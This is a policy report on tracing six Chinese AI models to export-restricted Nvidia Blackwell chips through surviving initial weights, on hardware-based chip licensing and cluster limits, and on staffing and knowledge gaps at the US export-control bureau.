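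Training changes most of the starting values, but some survive. A model has a row of weights for every token in its vocabulary, and the row for a token that never appears in the training text may keep its starting values. *SeedPrints*, a separate study of how to trace a model's origins, also found that random starting values have a lasting effect on a model's predictions.

DePue had to find both the seed and the layout, so he searched about six trillion combinations. A search that large will produce some strong matches by chance. According to Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, DePue calculated that the best accidental match would be about 8 standard deviations above chance, while the best match for each of his six main models was between 49 and 1,385. He then tested the matches on weights he had left out of the search.

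He also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had announced their hardware. "In every case, our method agrees with the public announcement," the report states, as quoted in Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. Agreement on all 24 models is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 12 percent, so this test alone would leave some doubt.

DePue ran the same software on a physical B300 and reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows in DeepSeek-V4-Flash bit for bit. Another 16 rows were very similar, and training had partly changed the remaining eight, according to iXBT's *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). An H100 reproduced none of the rows. For the older DeepSeek-V3, however, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed.

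### Six Chinese models

DePue matched six models, all released since April 2026, to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which American companies can't sell to China without a licence:

| Model | Developer | Processor units | Matching Nvidia chips | Test on a physical Blackwell chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 148 | B200 or B300 | 445 of 469 rows exact |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | None reported |
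| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | All 13 surviving rows reproduced |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | None reported |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | 148 | B200 or B300 | None reported |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | None reported |

These are probably not six separate training runs, because Moonshot made K3.1-Pro by training K3 further and the later model would have inherited the pattern.

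The main alternative explanation is that the developers used an AMD chip, the MI300X. It has 304 processor units, and DePue reproduced both layouts by switching off all but 148 or 152 of them. He could rule this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash because Nvidia and AMD chips round some numbers differently. Of the 377 surviving values that could distinguish them, 363 matched Nvidia's rounding and none matched AMD's. For the other five models, he considers AMD very unlikely because a developer would have had to set up its chips in this unusual way. Using the MI300X wouldn't clear the developers anyway, because it is also under export control.

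The latest models DePue examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun matched the older Hopper generation rather than Blackwell, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*. A Hopper match is less useful to an investigator because the H100 and H200 have the same layout as the H800, which Nvidia could once lawfully sell to China.

### What the pattern can't show

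The pattern identifies the type of chip that produced the starting values, which takes very little of the total computing. A developer could have done this on a Blackwell chip and then trained the model on another type of chip. According to DePue's report, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, the match "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training". It would be odd to use a large Blackwell cluster only for the first step, but a few rented Blackwell chips would leave the same pattern.

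Investigators would need other evidence for the remaining questions:

| Question | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Did Blackwell chips do the whole training run? | The developer's training records; a provider's chip-hours and power readings |
| Where were the chips? | Location checks made at the time; import records |
| Who owned them? | Sales records; the rental contract |
| Did anyone break the law? | All of these, with the date of access and any licence |

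The date matters because the law changed a week after DePue's report. Tom's Hardware wrote in mid-November that it did not seem illegal for Chinese companies to rent Blackwell chips abroad. The November remote-access rule now requires licences for large rentals, but all six models came out before it took effect. BIS maintains that some exports behind such rentals already needed a licence. Chips inside China would have needed a licence in any case, and nobody has reported one for these companies.

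DePue's estimates of how many chips the developers used are much weaker than his matches. He estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Flash needed 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwell chips for six to eight weeks, but his wider range is 250 to 4,500. He assumes that the same type of chip did all the training at 35 percent utilisation. His total for the five largest runs is about 12,000 chips, including 4,500 for Kimi K3. He has little confidence in these figures, and a regulator shouldn't use them to decide whether a customer exceeded a limit.

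Outside checking was still limited in mid-November. DePue said that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had confirmed his results, but he didn't name them. Accounts differ on whether he published all his code or offered some of it on request. According to Soha, the public files left out DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro, and no outside group had repeated all the tests on physical chips. No one, including the four developers, appears to have published a rebuttal. Any well-equipped laboratory could repeat the test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, since the model is public and a B300 is easy to rent outside China.

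The method will probably be less useful in future, because developers can easily defeat it. They could generate the starting values on an older chip, overwrite the unused rows before publishing the model, or keep the model private. DePue found no pattern in the later DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, though that doesn't show that DeepSeek removed one on purpose.

### The claims about DeepSeek and Moonshot

Reports that DeepSeek had Blackwell chips came out almost a year before DePue's study. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* put the number at several thousand. Its unnamed sources said smugglers had installed the chips in data centres abroad, waited for them to pass inspection, then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). Nvidia called the reports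 of smuggling far-fetched.

In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, which were probably in Inner Mongolia (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official wouldn't explain how the government knew, but expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of the chips. If DeepSeek tried to do so before releasing V4 in April, it missed the unused rows in V4-Flash.

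DePue's results support the claim that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips, and they don't depend on anonymous sources. They also suggest that DeepSeek used at least two kinds, since V4-Flash and V4-Pro have different layouts. But they can't distinguish smuggled chips in Inner Mongolia from rented ones in Malaysia, so they don't confirm the smuggling account or vindicate Nvidia.

Accounts of Moonshot's chips differ mainly on where the chips were. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that the company had acquired servers with GB300s, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). He wrote that it had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". A week later The Information reported that Moonshot had trained K3 on chips from at least two Chinese cloud providers because neither had enough Blackwells,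 according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. Both accounts could be true. The GB200 or GB300 layout in K3 fits what Kratsios said about the type of chip, but it doesn't show whether the chips were in Thailand.

Moonshot also discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe, mostly to serve users, according to CNBC's sources as cited in UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought Nvidia Blackwell access in Europe*. Even if the chips were all B200s, a cluster of 8,000 would be 24 times the limit in the November rule.

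The most specific claim is that Moonshot rented 32 B300 servers in China. Bloomberg obtained documents that appear to show the rental, which Moonshot disputes (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). With the usual eight chips per server, that would be 256 chips. Even if the documents are genuine, these servers probably didn't produce K3's starting values, because a B300 has 148 processor units and K3's layout matches 152. They would fit Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code better. That model mostly has Hopper patterns, but DePue found that a small part of it matches a B200 or B300.

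## Limiting or disabling chips remotely

Even if the documents about Moonshot's 32 rented servers are genuine, American officials have no way to switch the chips off. Hardware-enabled mechanisms, built into the chip or its firmware, could let them do so. People debating these mechanisms often call them all kill switches, but most designs would not shut anything down on command.

### Four different functions

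| Function | What the chip must contain | Who must hold the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting its use | Counters that the owner can't alter; a secret key for signing reports | The secret key stays in the chip; an inspector needs only the matching public key |
| Refusing to run without a licence | A usage meter, a fixed ID, secure memory for recording used licences, and a way to halt | The regulator keeps the key that signs licences; the chip stores the public key |
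| Limiting links to other chips | An identity key and a list or maximum number of permitted partners | Whoever may approve a larger group |
| Shutting down on command | A connection for receiving signed orders; a circuit that the owner can't bypass | Whoever may give the order |

Reporting is the least intrusive of these because it doesn't stop the chip from doing anything. An H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, link traffic and power use. But Samar Ansari of the University of Chester points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and that firmware can access them. They are therefore weak evidence when an owner wants to cheat.

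In most designs for export control, the chip stops working unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run. These designs don't rely on a shutdown command because smugglers could block it by disconnecting the chip from the internet.

### The life of an operating licence

An export licence is legal permission to ship a chip, while an operating licence is a small file without which the chip won't compute. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a minimal version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update. It would work like this:

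1. Issue: the owner sends the regulator the chip's ID. If the regulator approves, it signs a file containing that ID, a licence number and an allowance. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, or about six days at an H100's usual speed of some 1.8 billion cycles per second.
2. Check: when the chip starts, it confirms that its firmware is genuine. It then checks the regulator's signature, the ID, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before. If a check fails, the chip won't compute.
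3. Use: the chip records the licence number in secure memory and counts down the allowance as it works.
4. Expiry: at zero, the chip halts and looks for another stored licence. A similar scheme from the research organisation RAND would slow it to 1 percent of its normal performance.
5. Renewal: the owner requests more licences. The regulator can first ask for an attestation that the chip has used the old ones, which makes stockpiling harder.

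To disable a chip, the regulator simply stops issuing licences for it.

A network failure doesn't stop a chip that still has a stored licence, since all the checks happen inside the chip. Owners of machines that are never online could request licences by email, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that someone could deliver them physically. But a chip whose licence runs out during an outage halts even if its owner has done nothing wrong. In an ordinary training run, one halted chip can stop the rest.

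Owners will therefore want spare licences. Four spares of about six days each would cover an outage of more than three weeks, but they would also let an owner keep using its chips for that long after the regulator had cut it off. Allowing more spares protects honest owners from longer outages but makes it slower to stop dishonest ones.

The chip's memory also limits how short a licence can be. The safest way to record used licences is with fuses that the chip can blow only once, and Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one of 100 fuses, six-day licences would last less than two years, and a chip with a five-year life would need licences of at least 18 days. Restarts would use up the fuses sooner, because a chip loses the rest of its current licence when the power goes off. The chip could instead request new approval from the regulator at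 every start. It would then need no record of old licences, but it could not restart during an outage.

Anyone with the chipmaker's signing key could produce firmware that skips the licence check, because the chip finds the regulator's public key in firmware that the chipmaker signs. Petrie thinks chipmakers could deliver the licence files but should not decide who gets a licence, because they have a commercial interest in the decision. Even under that arrangement, a regulator would depend on Nvidia to protect its signing key and release sound firmware.

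One bad release could do lasting damage, since any chip that hasn't yet moved to a later version could keep using it. Nvidia made this kind of mistake in 2021, when it limited cryptocurrency mining on a gaming card and within weeks accidentally released a driver that removed the limit.

### Representative Foster's licensing plan

In May 2025, Representative Bill Foster was planning a bill on chip exports, according to Reuters. It would have given the Commerce Department six months to write rules requiring chips to prove their location and preventing them from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls. The second requirement was technically harder, but Foster thought it was time to ask chipmakers how they would meet it.

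In Petrie's design, the second part would require Commerce, or someone acting for it, to hold a signing key and issue a file for every covered chip. Commerce would also need a policy for chips that don't require an export licence, such as those sold to Japan. Those chips would be an obvious target for smugglers if they left the factory unlocked.

A chip that checked its licence only at start-up could run for years without restarting, so the rule would also need a usage meter. A valid licence file works anywhere, so a chip diverted from Singapore to Shenzhen would keep running until its licences ran out, and Commerce would have to know of the diversion to refuse new ones. The location checks and licences in Foster's plan therefore belong together, because a missed check would give Commerce a reason to withhold the next licence.

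The Chip Security Act cannot be read to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A geofencing mechanism disables a chip outside a permitted area. The clause only prevents officials from using the act to demand such mechanisms. A chipmaker could still add one voluntarily, and BIS could try to require one under another law. The clause is therefore weaker than the explicit ban described by the Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill. Nobody outside the negotiations can yet check whether the clause is in the defence bill.

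### Limiting how chips connect

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes two ways to keep an owner from building a large cluster. In a "fixed set", the manufacturer assembles a group of chips with fast links to each other but only a slow connection to anything else. With an "adjustable cap", each chip checks the identity of any chip that tries to connect and accepts only a limited number of them, and a regulator can raise or lower that limit.

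A fixed set of partner chips is simpler, but the manufacturer or regulator needs a secure way to approve replacements when chips fail. An adjustable cap needs stronger protection because an owner could try to forge the order that raises it. One way to enforce a cap is to encrypt everything a chip sends and give the decryption keys only to approved partners. The H100 has circuits that encrypt traffic between it and the server's main processor, but it would probably need more of these circuits to encrypt its fast links to other chips.

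BIS once asked for comments on limiting data transfer outside an approved group to less than 1 gigabyte per second, according to Ansari. That is a small fraction of the H100's 900 gigabytes per second, but newer training methods have made this kind of limit much less useful. Google trained a model across four regions using 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which is less than 1 gigabyte (8 gigabits) per second.

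Another weakness of link limits is that an attacker may need to compromise only a few chips to bridge two limited groups, because the groups can train separately and exchange only their averaged results. Licences don't have this weakness, because a smuggler who wants to use 1,000 unlicensed chips has to defeat the licence check on every one.

### The draft rule of March 2026

Under a draft American export rule, installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could have needed a licence, Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters on 5 March 2026. The draft offered an exemption if the exporter, such as Nvidia or AMD, monitored the chips and the buyer agreed to use software that prevented them from being linked to other chips in a cluster. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes the benefit for small orders as faster approval and gives the size limit in Nvidia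 GB300s.

The exemption depended on software that could recognise a cluster and that the buyer couldn't tamper with. Operators have programs that show how their machines are connected, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* doubts that these could enforce a limit securely, since the owner of the servers may find cheap ways around them. Data centres also mix equipment from several suppliers. Moving the check into network cards or switches wouldn't solve the problem, because each detects only the devices directly connected to it.

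The drafters also needed to define a cluster. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72 linked chips, so a ban on all links would have banned the product. If the ban applied only to links with chips outside the installation, the buyer could have used up to 1,000 GB300s together. Arcee trained Trinity Large in 33 days on 2,048 similar chips, so half as many could have trained it in a little over two months. By the export rules' measure, 1,000 such chips have more than four times the computing power that now triggers a licence for remote access.

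The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March, about two weeks after sending it to other agencies, so these assumptions were never tested. An industry source told Axios that the draft was "diffusion 2.0", a reference to Biden's AI Diffusion Rule. An American official said that it "was always a draft and remains a draft", according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. A former official thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement within the administration about how to balance AI supremacy and national security. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule that BIS adopted in November, which uses licences for particular countries and data centres.

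### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, rates 20 mechanisms, including administrative ones such as customer checks, on a scale adapted from the one engineers use for new technology:

| Rating | Standard | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or product exists | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspections, closing a customer's account, export controls |
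| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | KYC checks, location checks by software, chip registries, limits on cluster size set outside the chip |
| Requires research and development | Plausible, but without a working prototype | FLOP counters built for regulation, proof of how a model was trained, off-switches, licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | An idea without a clear way to build it | Link limits inside the chip, training runs that several governments must approve together |

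Some mechanisms have more than one rating. For example, a government can already require developers to register large training runs, but using chips to enforce registration still needs research.

Ansari based the ratings on work published from 2022 to 2026 and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The ratings are one author's judgements, not the results of tests or a survey of engineers, and they can't account for secret work at chipmakers or intelligence agencies. The overall pattern is still convincing. Nearly everything that is ready relies on companies' records, officials or inspectors, while most of the mechanisms that would let rival governments check each other through the chips themselves need research. Ansari advises governments to fund that research before passing laws that depend on its success.

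### RAND, FlexHEG and the time needed

RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, examined both operating licences and fixed sets. It compared licensing to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks chip features for customers who pay. But a smuggler with a locked H100 has much more reason to attack the chip than Intel's customers do. According to Ansari, RAND found that the H100's security features don't protect the chip's operation against physical attack, and that more research is needed on keeping such mechanisms secure when an adversary has the chip.

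A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a second processor in a sealed case with the AI chip to check the instructions and data going in and out. If someone opens the case, the device erases its keys and can permanently disable the chip. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), published on the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's website, requires that nobody be able to bypass the checks without destroying the device, and that governments be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

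Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, think FlexHEG would be most useful in international agreements, where a country could prove claims about what its chips had done and would do. The FlexHEG designers are confident that some version is feasible, but Ansari quotes their warning that early versions "may need to compromise on security". A version that did so would fail the memo's first requirement. Nobody has published how much the second processor would slow the chip.

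Time estimates vary mainly with how much physical protection the chip needs:

| Mechanism | Estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing by firmware, proof of concept | 3 months | Petrie |
| Licensing by firmware, sturdier version | 6 months; in use within a year | Petrie |
| Licensing built into new chips | 2–4 years | Petrie, citing earlier work |
| On-chip mechanisms in widespread use | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 more years | Aarne and colleagues, cited by Ansari |
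| FlexHEG with strong physical security | Several years | FlexHEG's designers |

Petrie's one-year estimate is compatible with Ansari's rating of hardware licensing as a research problem, because Petrie accepts that someone with expensive equipment could break the firmware version. Under the longer estimates, development that began in 2026 would produce widespread use between late 2031 and 2034. That may be too late, because governments can impose these mechanisms only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and in Ansari's pessimistic scenario that leverage fades by about 2032.

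*The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that chips already sold will remain in use for years. A firmware update could bring some of them into a licensing scheme, and Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier export approval in future. Neither incentive would persuade holders of smuggled chips, who have no warranty.

### Evidence of tampering

No chip is safe from an attacker with unlimited money and time, so Ansari asks what protection is enough against three kinds of opponent. Companies trying to avoid a rule will mostly look for software flaws, which signed firmware can make much harder to exploit. Well-funded criminals might disturb a chip's power supply at the moment it checks a licence. Governments can open a chip and rewire its circuits with a beam of charged particles, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. A government might instead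 add a hidden flaw to the design or at the factory, which would affect every chip made there.

Protection against the first two only needs to make cheating more expensive than complying. For governments, Ansari proposes that an attack should leave traces an inspector could find, such as a broken seal or a mismatch with the registry. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses seals on nuclear material in a similar way. A country could break them, but it would run a serious risk of discovery.

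This standard makes sense for a treaty, because members agree to inspections and want to appear honest. It doesn't suit smuggled chips, because no American inspector will examine an H100 in a Chinese data centre, so a broken seal there would have no consequences. An export rule that relies on licensing needs chips that resist tampering, or at least cost more to unlock than they are worth.

Whether the locks can withstand physical attack affects whether companies should be allowed to sell locked chips in China. Petrie suggests that chipmakers might adopt licensing if it let them sell to customers whom export controls now exclude. Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, proposes looser export limits for chips with security features, but not for sales to China or Russia, whose governments would have the skill and motive to remove those features. Burga's argument is more persuasive,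 given RAND's doubts that the locks would withstand physical attack.

Under Burga's plan, a company in a less trusted country could receive 200 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, or 1,700 if the chips had approved features. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) also recommended using export rules as an incentive for chipmakers. Under Burga's sample rule, features that slow a diverted chip could qualify after ten months, though Burga concedes that some may need years of research. The plan would also need rewriting because it amends an exemption in the Diffusion Rule, which has been repealed.

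### Who could misuse the keys

Nvidia's warning that hackers could use a kill switch applies most strongly to a shutdown command, since one stolen key might stop many chips at once. If chips instead need renewable licences to run, a thief with the licensing key could run chips without permission but couldn't switch off anyone else's. An attacker would have to block renewals to do that, and stored licences would give owners time to respond. An error in the licensing code is probably a greater danger to honest customers, because it could halt a whole cluster. Petrie recommends independent testing, rewards for people who report flaws, and licences that need signatures from several regulators.

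Foreign buyers may distrust the chips even if the code works well. American lawmakers had been publicly discussing location checks and start-up locks since May 2025 when China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20 that July. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* argues that building enforcement into American chips reduces foreign trust and helps rival suppliers.

Supporters see a commercial benefit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that companies could keep selling to third countries if chips stopped working after being smuggled somewhere forbidden. That might appeal to buyers in Malaysia, but a Japanese company that can already buy the same chips freely would gain nothing.

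Misuse by the government that holds the keys is harder to prevent with engineering. Under the March 2026 draft, countries that wanted 200,000 chips or more might have to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, told Alper and Nellis that the draft's worldwide scope raised concerns about negotiating leverage over allies. An export licence gives Washington that leverage once, before delivery, but with operating licences it could make new demands at every renewal, after the buyer had built a data centre around the chips.

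The FlexHEG designers propose requiring approval from all or most of a group of governments. A majority rule would stop one country from cutting off another on its own. But if too many members delayed their signatures, honest owners' chips would stop as well. Ansari lists how to handle an unresponsive member as an open question for designers of joint control.

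## Getting the technical knowledge into government

Joint control of chip licences raises questions that no engineer can answer yet. Officials who write compute rules also lack a lot of information that engineers, companies and foreign customs offices already have. Hiring more engineers would close only some of these gaps.

### Four kinds of missing knowledge

| What officials lack | Example | Remedy |
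|---|---|---|
| Facts that engineers know | Delaying a chip's reply makes the chip look farther away, not closer | Engineers who read a rule before officials issue it |
| Facts that only companies hold | How many working chips an honest data centre leaves switched off | A compulsory survey, with protection for trade secrets |
| Facts that nobody has yet | How well a workload monitor performs on a cluster of thousands of chips | Research and trials before a rule depends on the answer |
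| Facts behind a legal barrier | How many AI servers left Malaysia last month, and for where | New record-keeping duties and agreements with foreign customs services |

A CSIS paper written for policymakers lists artificial delays, along with proxies and private networks, among the ways to fake a chip's location. These tricks can fool a system that relies on internet addresses, but not a ping check that sets a maximum distance. An engineer could explain the difference in ten minutes. Biden's 2023 order had a similar flaw, since its cluster limit did not specify a number format. Such errors are easy to fix if someone with the technical knowledge sees the draft.

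Engineers in government could not work out on their own how many chips honest owners leave switched off. CSIS points out that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that doesn't respond to a location check may be idle. If owners switch off 2 percent of a million chips, 20,000 won't respond. At 10 percent, 100,000 won't, and a rule requiring an inspection for each one would be unworkable. BIS has long used the Defense Production Act to make manufacturers answer surveys, and it could collect this figure from many operators at once. Asking one company informally would be quicker, but a company that opposes location checks has a reason to overstate the figure.

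Getting foreign customs records is a legal problem. Matt Borman, a former senior BIS official, said the bureau could benefit from more information about controlled goods leaving third countries, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official* (2025). American officials can look up exports from American ports, but only Malaysia's customs service, for example, has the declarations for goods leaving Kuala Lumpur. BIS has more control over the records that chip buyers keep. It already requires inventory logs from the data centres it approves in advance, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest that it could require them from other buyers too.

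### The research that nobody has done

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, compiled a list of research that governments would need in order to regulate AI well. Six of the problems bear directly on compute rules. Researchers have made progress on most of them since:

| Problem | Work since 2024 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing chip and cluster specifications | BIS added memory bandwidth to its H200 rule | A tested measure that covers both training and inference |
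| Classifying workloads | Two experiments recognised training with 97–98 percent accuracy | A trial on thousands of chips, and any error rate for reinforcement learning |
| Verifying a chip's location | Nvidia built a tool to follow the H100 prototype | An independent test with operators who try to cheat |
| Verifying what a job computed | Researchers designed and simulated a gateway that records cluster traffic | A physical device, and a check of a leading model's training |
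| Making hardware resist tampering | The FlexHEG team designed a sealed case for chips | Published attacks on a finished device, and its effect on speed |
| Enforcing limits on use | Petrie worked out how operating licences could run in firmware | A working prototype on an AI chip |

The remaining work is mostly testing at full scale or against someone trying to cheat. A university group can rent eight chips for such work but can seldom rent 8,000. The US Energy Department could help, because its laboratories run large supercomputers, including Perlmutter in California, which has more than 7,000 Nvidia A100s. The department also reviews export licences, so its staff could use the results directly.

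CSIS recommends an independent feasibility review before Congress requires new features in chips. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards body, would lead the review and separate credible tools from start-ups' unproven claims. The chip industry also wants a feasibility review. A review without a deadline would suit companies that want no rule, because it could delay one indefinitely. Congress could avoid this by setting a deadline and requiring NIST to publish the test results.

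### Staff and data at BIS

The best evidence on BIS's capacity is *Commerce Should Improve Workforce Planning and Information Sharing*, a June 2025 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies for Congress. It found that BIS's funded positions grew from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, but 104 of the 182 new positions went to an office that protects communications supply chains, a separate job from export control. The unit that writes export rules and reviews licences had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while the number of applications it processed rose by 53 percent between 2013 and 2023.

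BIS last made a long-term staffing plan for the whole bureau in 2016. It told GAO it had used a model in 2024 to estimate how many enforcement and technical experts it needed, but did not give GAO the model. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether its requests for engineers match the work. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to write a new plan.

Since then the money has gone mainly to enforcement. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, set out the latest request to Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026). The table combines his figures with GAO's and adds two from other sources. The 2025 budget comes from *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026), testimony by BIS's enforcement chief, Peters. The number of officers abroad comes from Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025).

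| | 2024 or 2025 | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 247 | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 12 | 25 | 65 |

The budget request for fiscal year 2027 would give the whole Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) $450 million, up from $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*. It would add 370 enforcement positions but only 38 for specialised engineers and technical experts. These experts would mainly support enforcement, for example by assessing seized goods or testifying in court, so they might have little time to review draft rules. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* notes that BIS has said nothing about using the money to reduce the licence backlog or improve its guidance to companies.

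The officers abroad already have a heavy workload. BIS made 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 financial year, and officers posted abroad did about 88 percent of them, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Only 54 of the checks took place before shipment. The 12 officers abroad therefore averaged about 135 checks each, or more than one every two working days, across every kind of controlled product. An officer on that schedule has little time to count the chips in a large data centre.

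The number of officers in place is uncertain. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), a partisan outlet's summary of reporting by The Atlantic, puts the number of BIS agents overseas at about a dozen. Kessler's 25 may include vacant positions or officials who aren't agents. Reuters has reported that BIS left posts for export control officers in China unfilled.

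The government already has some of the missing knowledge, but it is split across separate systems. BIS processes licence applications in an unclassified system, while reviewers at the Defense, Energy and State departments use a classified one. BIS keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a third, classified site that few reviewers outside BIS can open. Energy Department officials told GAO that they don't always know such a report exists. Some reviewers have recommended refusing a licence just to start a dispute process in which BIS shares more information. A shared search tool would help reviewers more than new monitoring technology would. BIS requested $3.5 million in its 2025 budget to begin modernising its systems.

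### Turnover in 2025 and 2026

BIS's headcount had fallen by 101, or 19 percent, since 2024, according to government personnel data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a reprint of an April 2026 Bloomberg report. Nearly a fifth of the licensing unit had left, including the director responsible for semiconductor licences and at least 15 licensing officers. Ten of the unit's 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025.

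Four former officials gave a similar account in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. They said up to 50 skilled people had left in 18 months, including the department's "key expert on chips". Two of the most experienced, Borman and Eileen Albanese, left in early 2025. Borman had been there for more than 30 years, and Albanese had helped develop the chip controls.

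A person familiar with the bureau disputed the damage on the administration's side, telling Bloomberg that many who left were disgruntled employees who didn't want to change how they worked, and that BIS aimed to have 100 more staff by July 2026. But most of the money for new positions was for enforcement, so BIS may still lack people who understand chips even if it met that target.

Licences also took longer in 2025, averaging 62 days compared with 38 in 2023, according to a July 2026 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Lost staff are only one possible cause. Licensing officers had orders to pause all processing for part of early 2025, the government shut down for 43 days that year, and several people told Bloomberg that Kessler insisted on being able to review nearly every licence himself. The person familiar with the bureau denied that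 closer control by its leaders had caused a backlog.

### The AI institutes

Three newer agencies employ people who understand AI models, but their work on compute is limited. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, is part of NIST, which is in the same department as BIS. It tests models, largely under voluntary agreements with developers, and can't inspect a data centre. Congress provided up to $10 million to establish the institute in 2024, less than the $11.7 million that BIS now wants for engineers and technical experts.

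The UK AI Security Institute is larger, with about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also concentrates on models and has no power to demand records about chips. Its tests can still help people who write compute rules. For instance, they can measure how much a model improves with extra inference compute, which training thresholds don't count.

The EU AI Office has the most direct responsibility for compute because it applies the AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines let a developer estimate training compute either from its chips and their running time or from the size of the model and its training data. An official who gets both figures can compare them and ask about a large difference. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce requests for documents with fines. A panel of up to 60 independent experts can also alert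 the office to risky models. The EU has solved part of the legal access problem, but its powers cover developers' models, not chip resale.

None of the three appears to publish how many of its staff specialise in chips or data centres.

There is also very little evidence about what individual officials know. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of local policymakers in 2022 and 2023, many of whom reported feeling underprepared and poorly informed about AI decisions. But the survey did not test their knowledge, and local governments don't write export rules. No published survey seems to have tested members of Congress, their staff or export-control officials on chips, clusters or cloud computing. The common claim that policymakers don't understand compute therefore depends on anecdotes and on mistakes in their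 drafts. The mistakes are better evidence, though what looks like a mistake may be a political compromise that the drafters understood.

### Who supplies the facts when rules are written

According to GAO, BIS worked with six other agencies on the 2022 and 2023 chip rules and used comments from industry to clarify them. But it put the 2022 rules into force before the comment period ended so that buyers couldn't stockpile chips. It took the same approach with the November 2026 remote-access rule. The companies that could spot a mistake in advance could also warn their customers to buy early. Engineers on BIS's staff, or outside advisers bound to secrecy, could catch some mistakes without warning buyers.

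BIS has technical advisory committees to bring in outside experts, but its current leadership has let them become inactive, according to William Reinsch, a former head of the bureau, in CSIS's *Management Matters*. He also writes that the leadership told staff not to maintain contact with private industry. Reinsch argues that BIS falls behind on technology as a result, since only the people who develop new products know what is happening in the field. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026) likewise describes the department as emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. In June, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet 2026) reported that the bill includes the formation of technical advisory committees, though Congress would also have to make sure that the committees meet.

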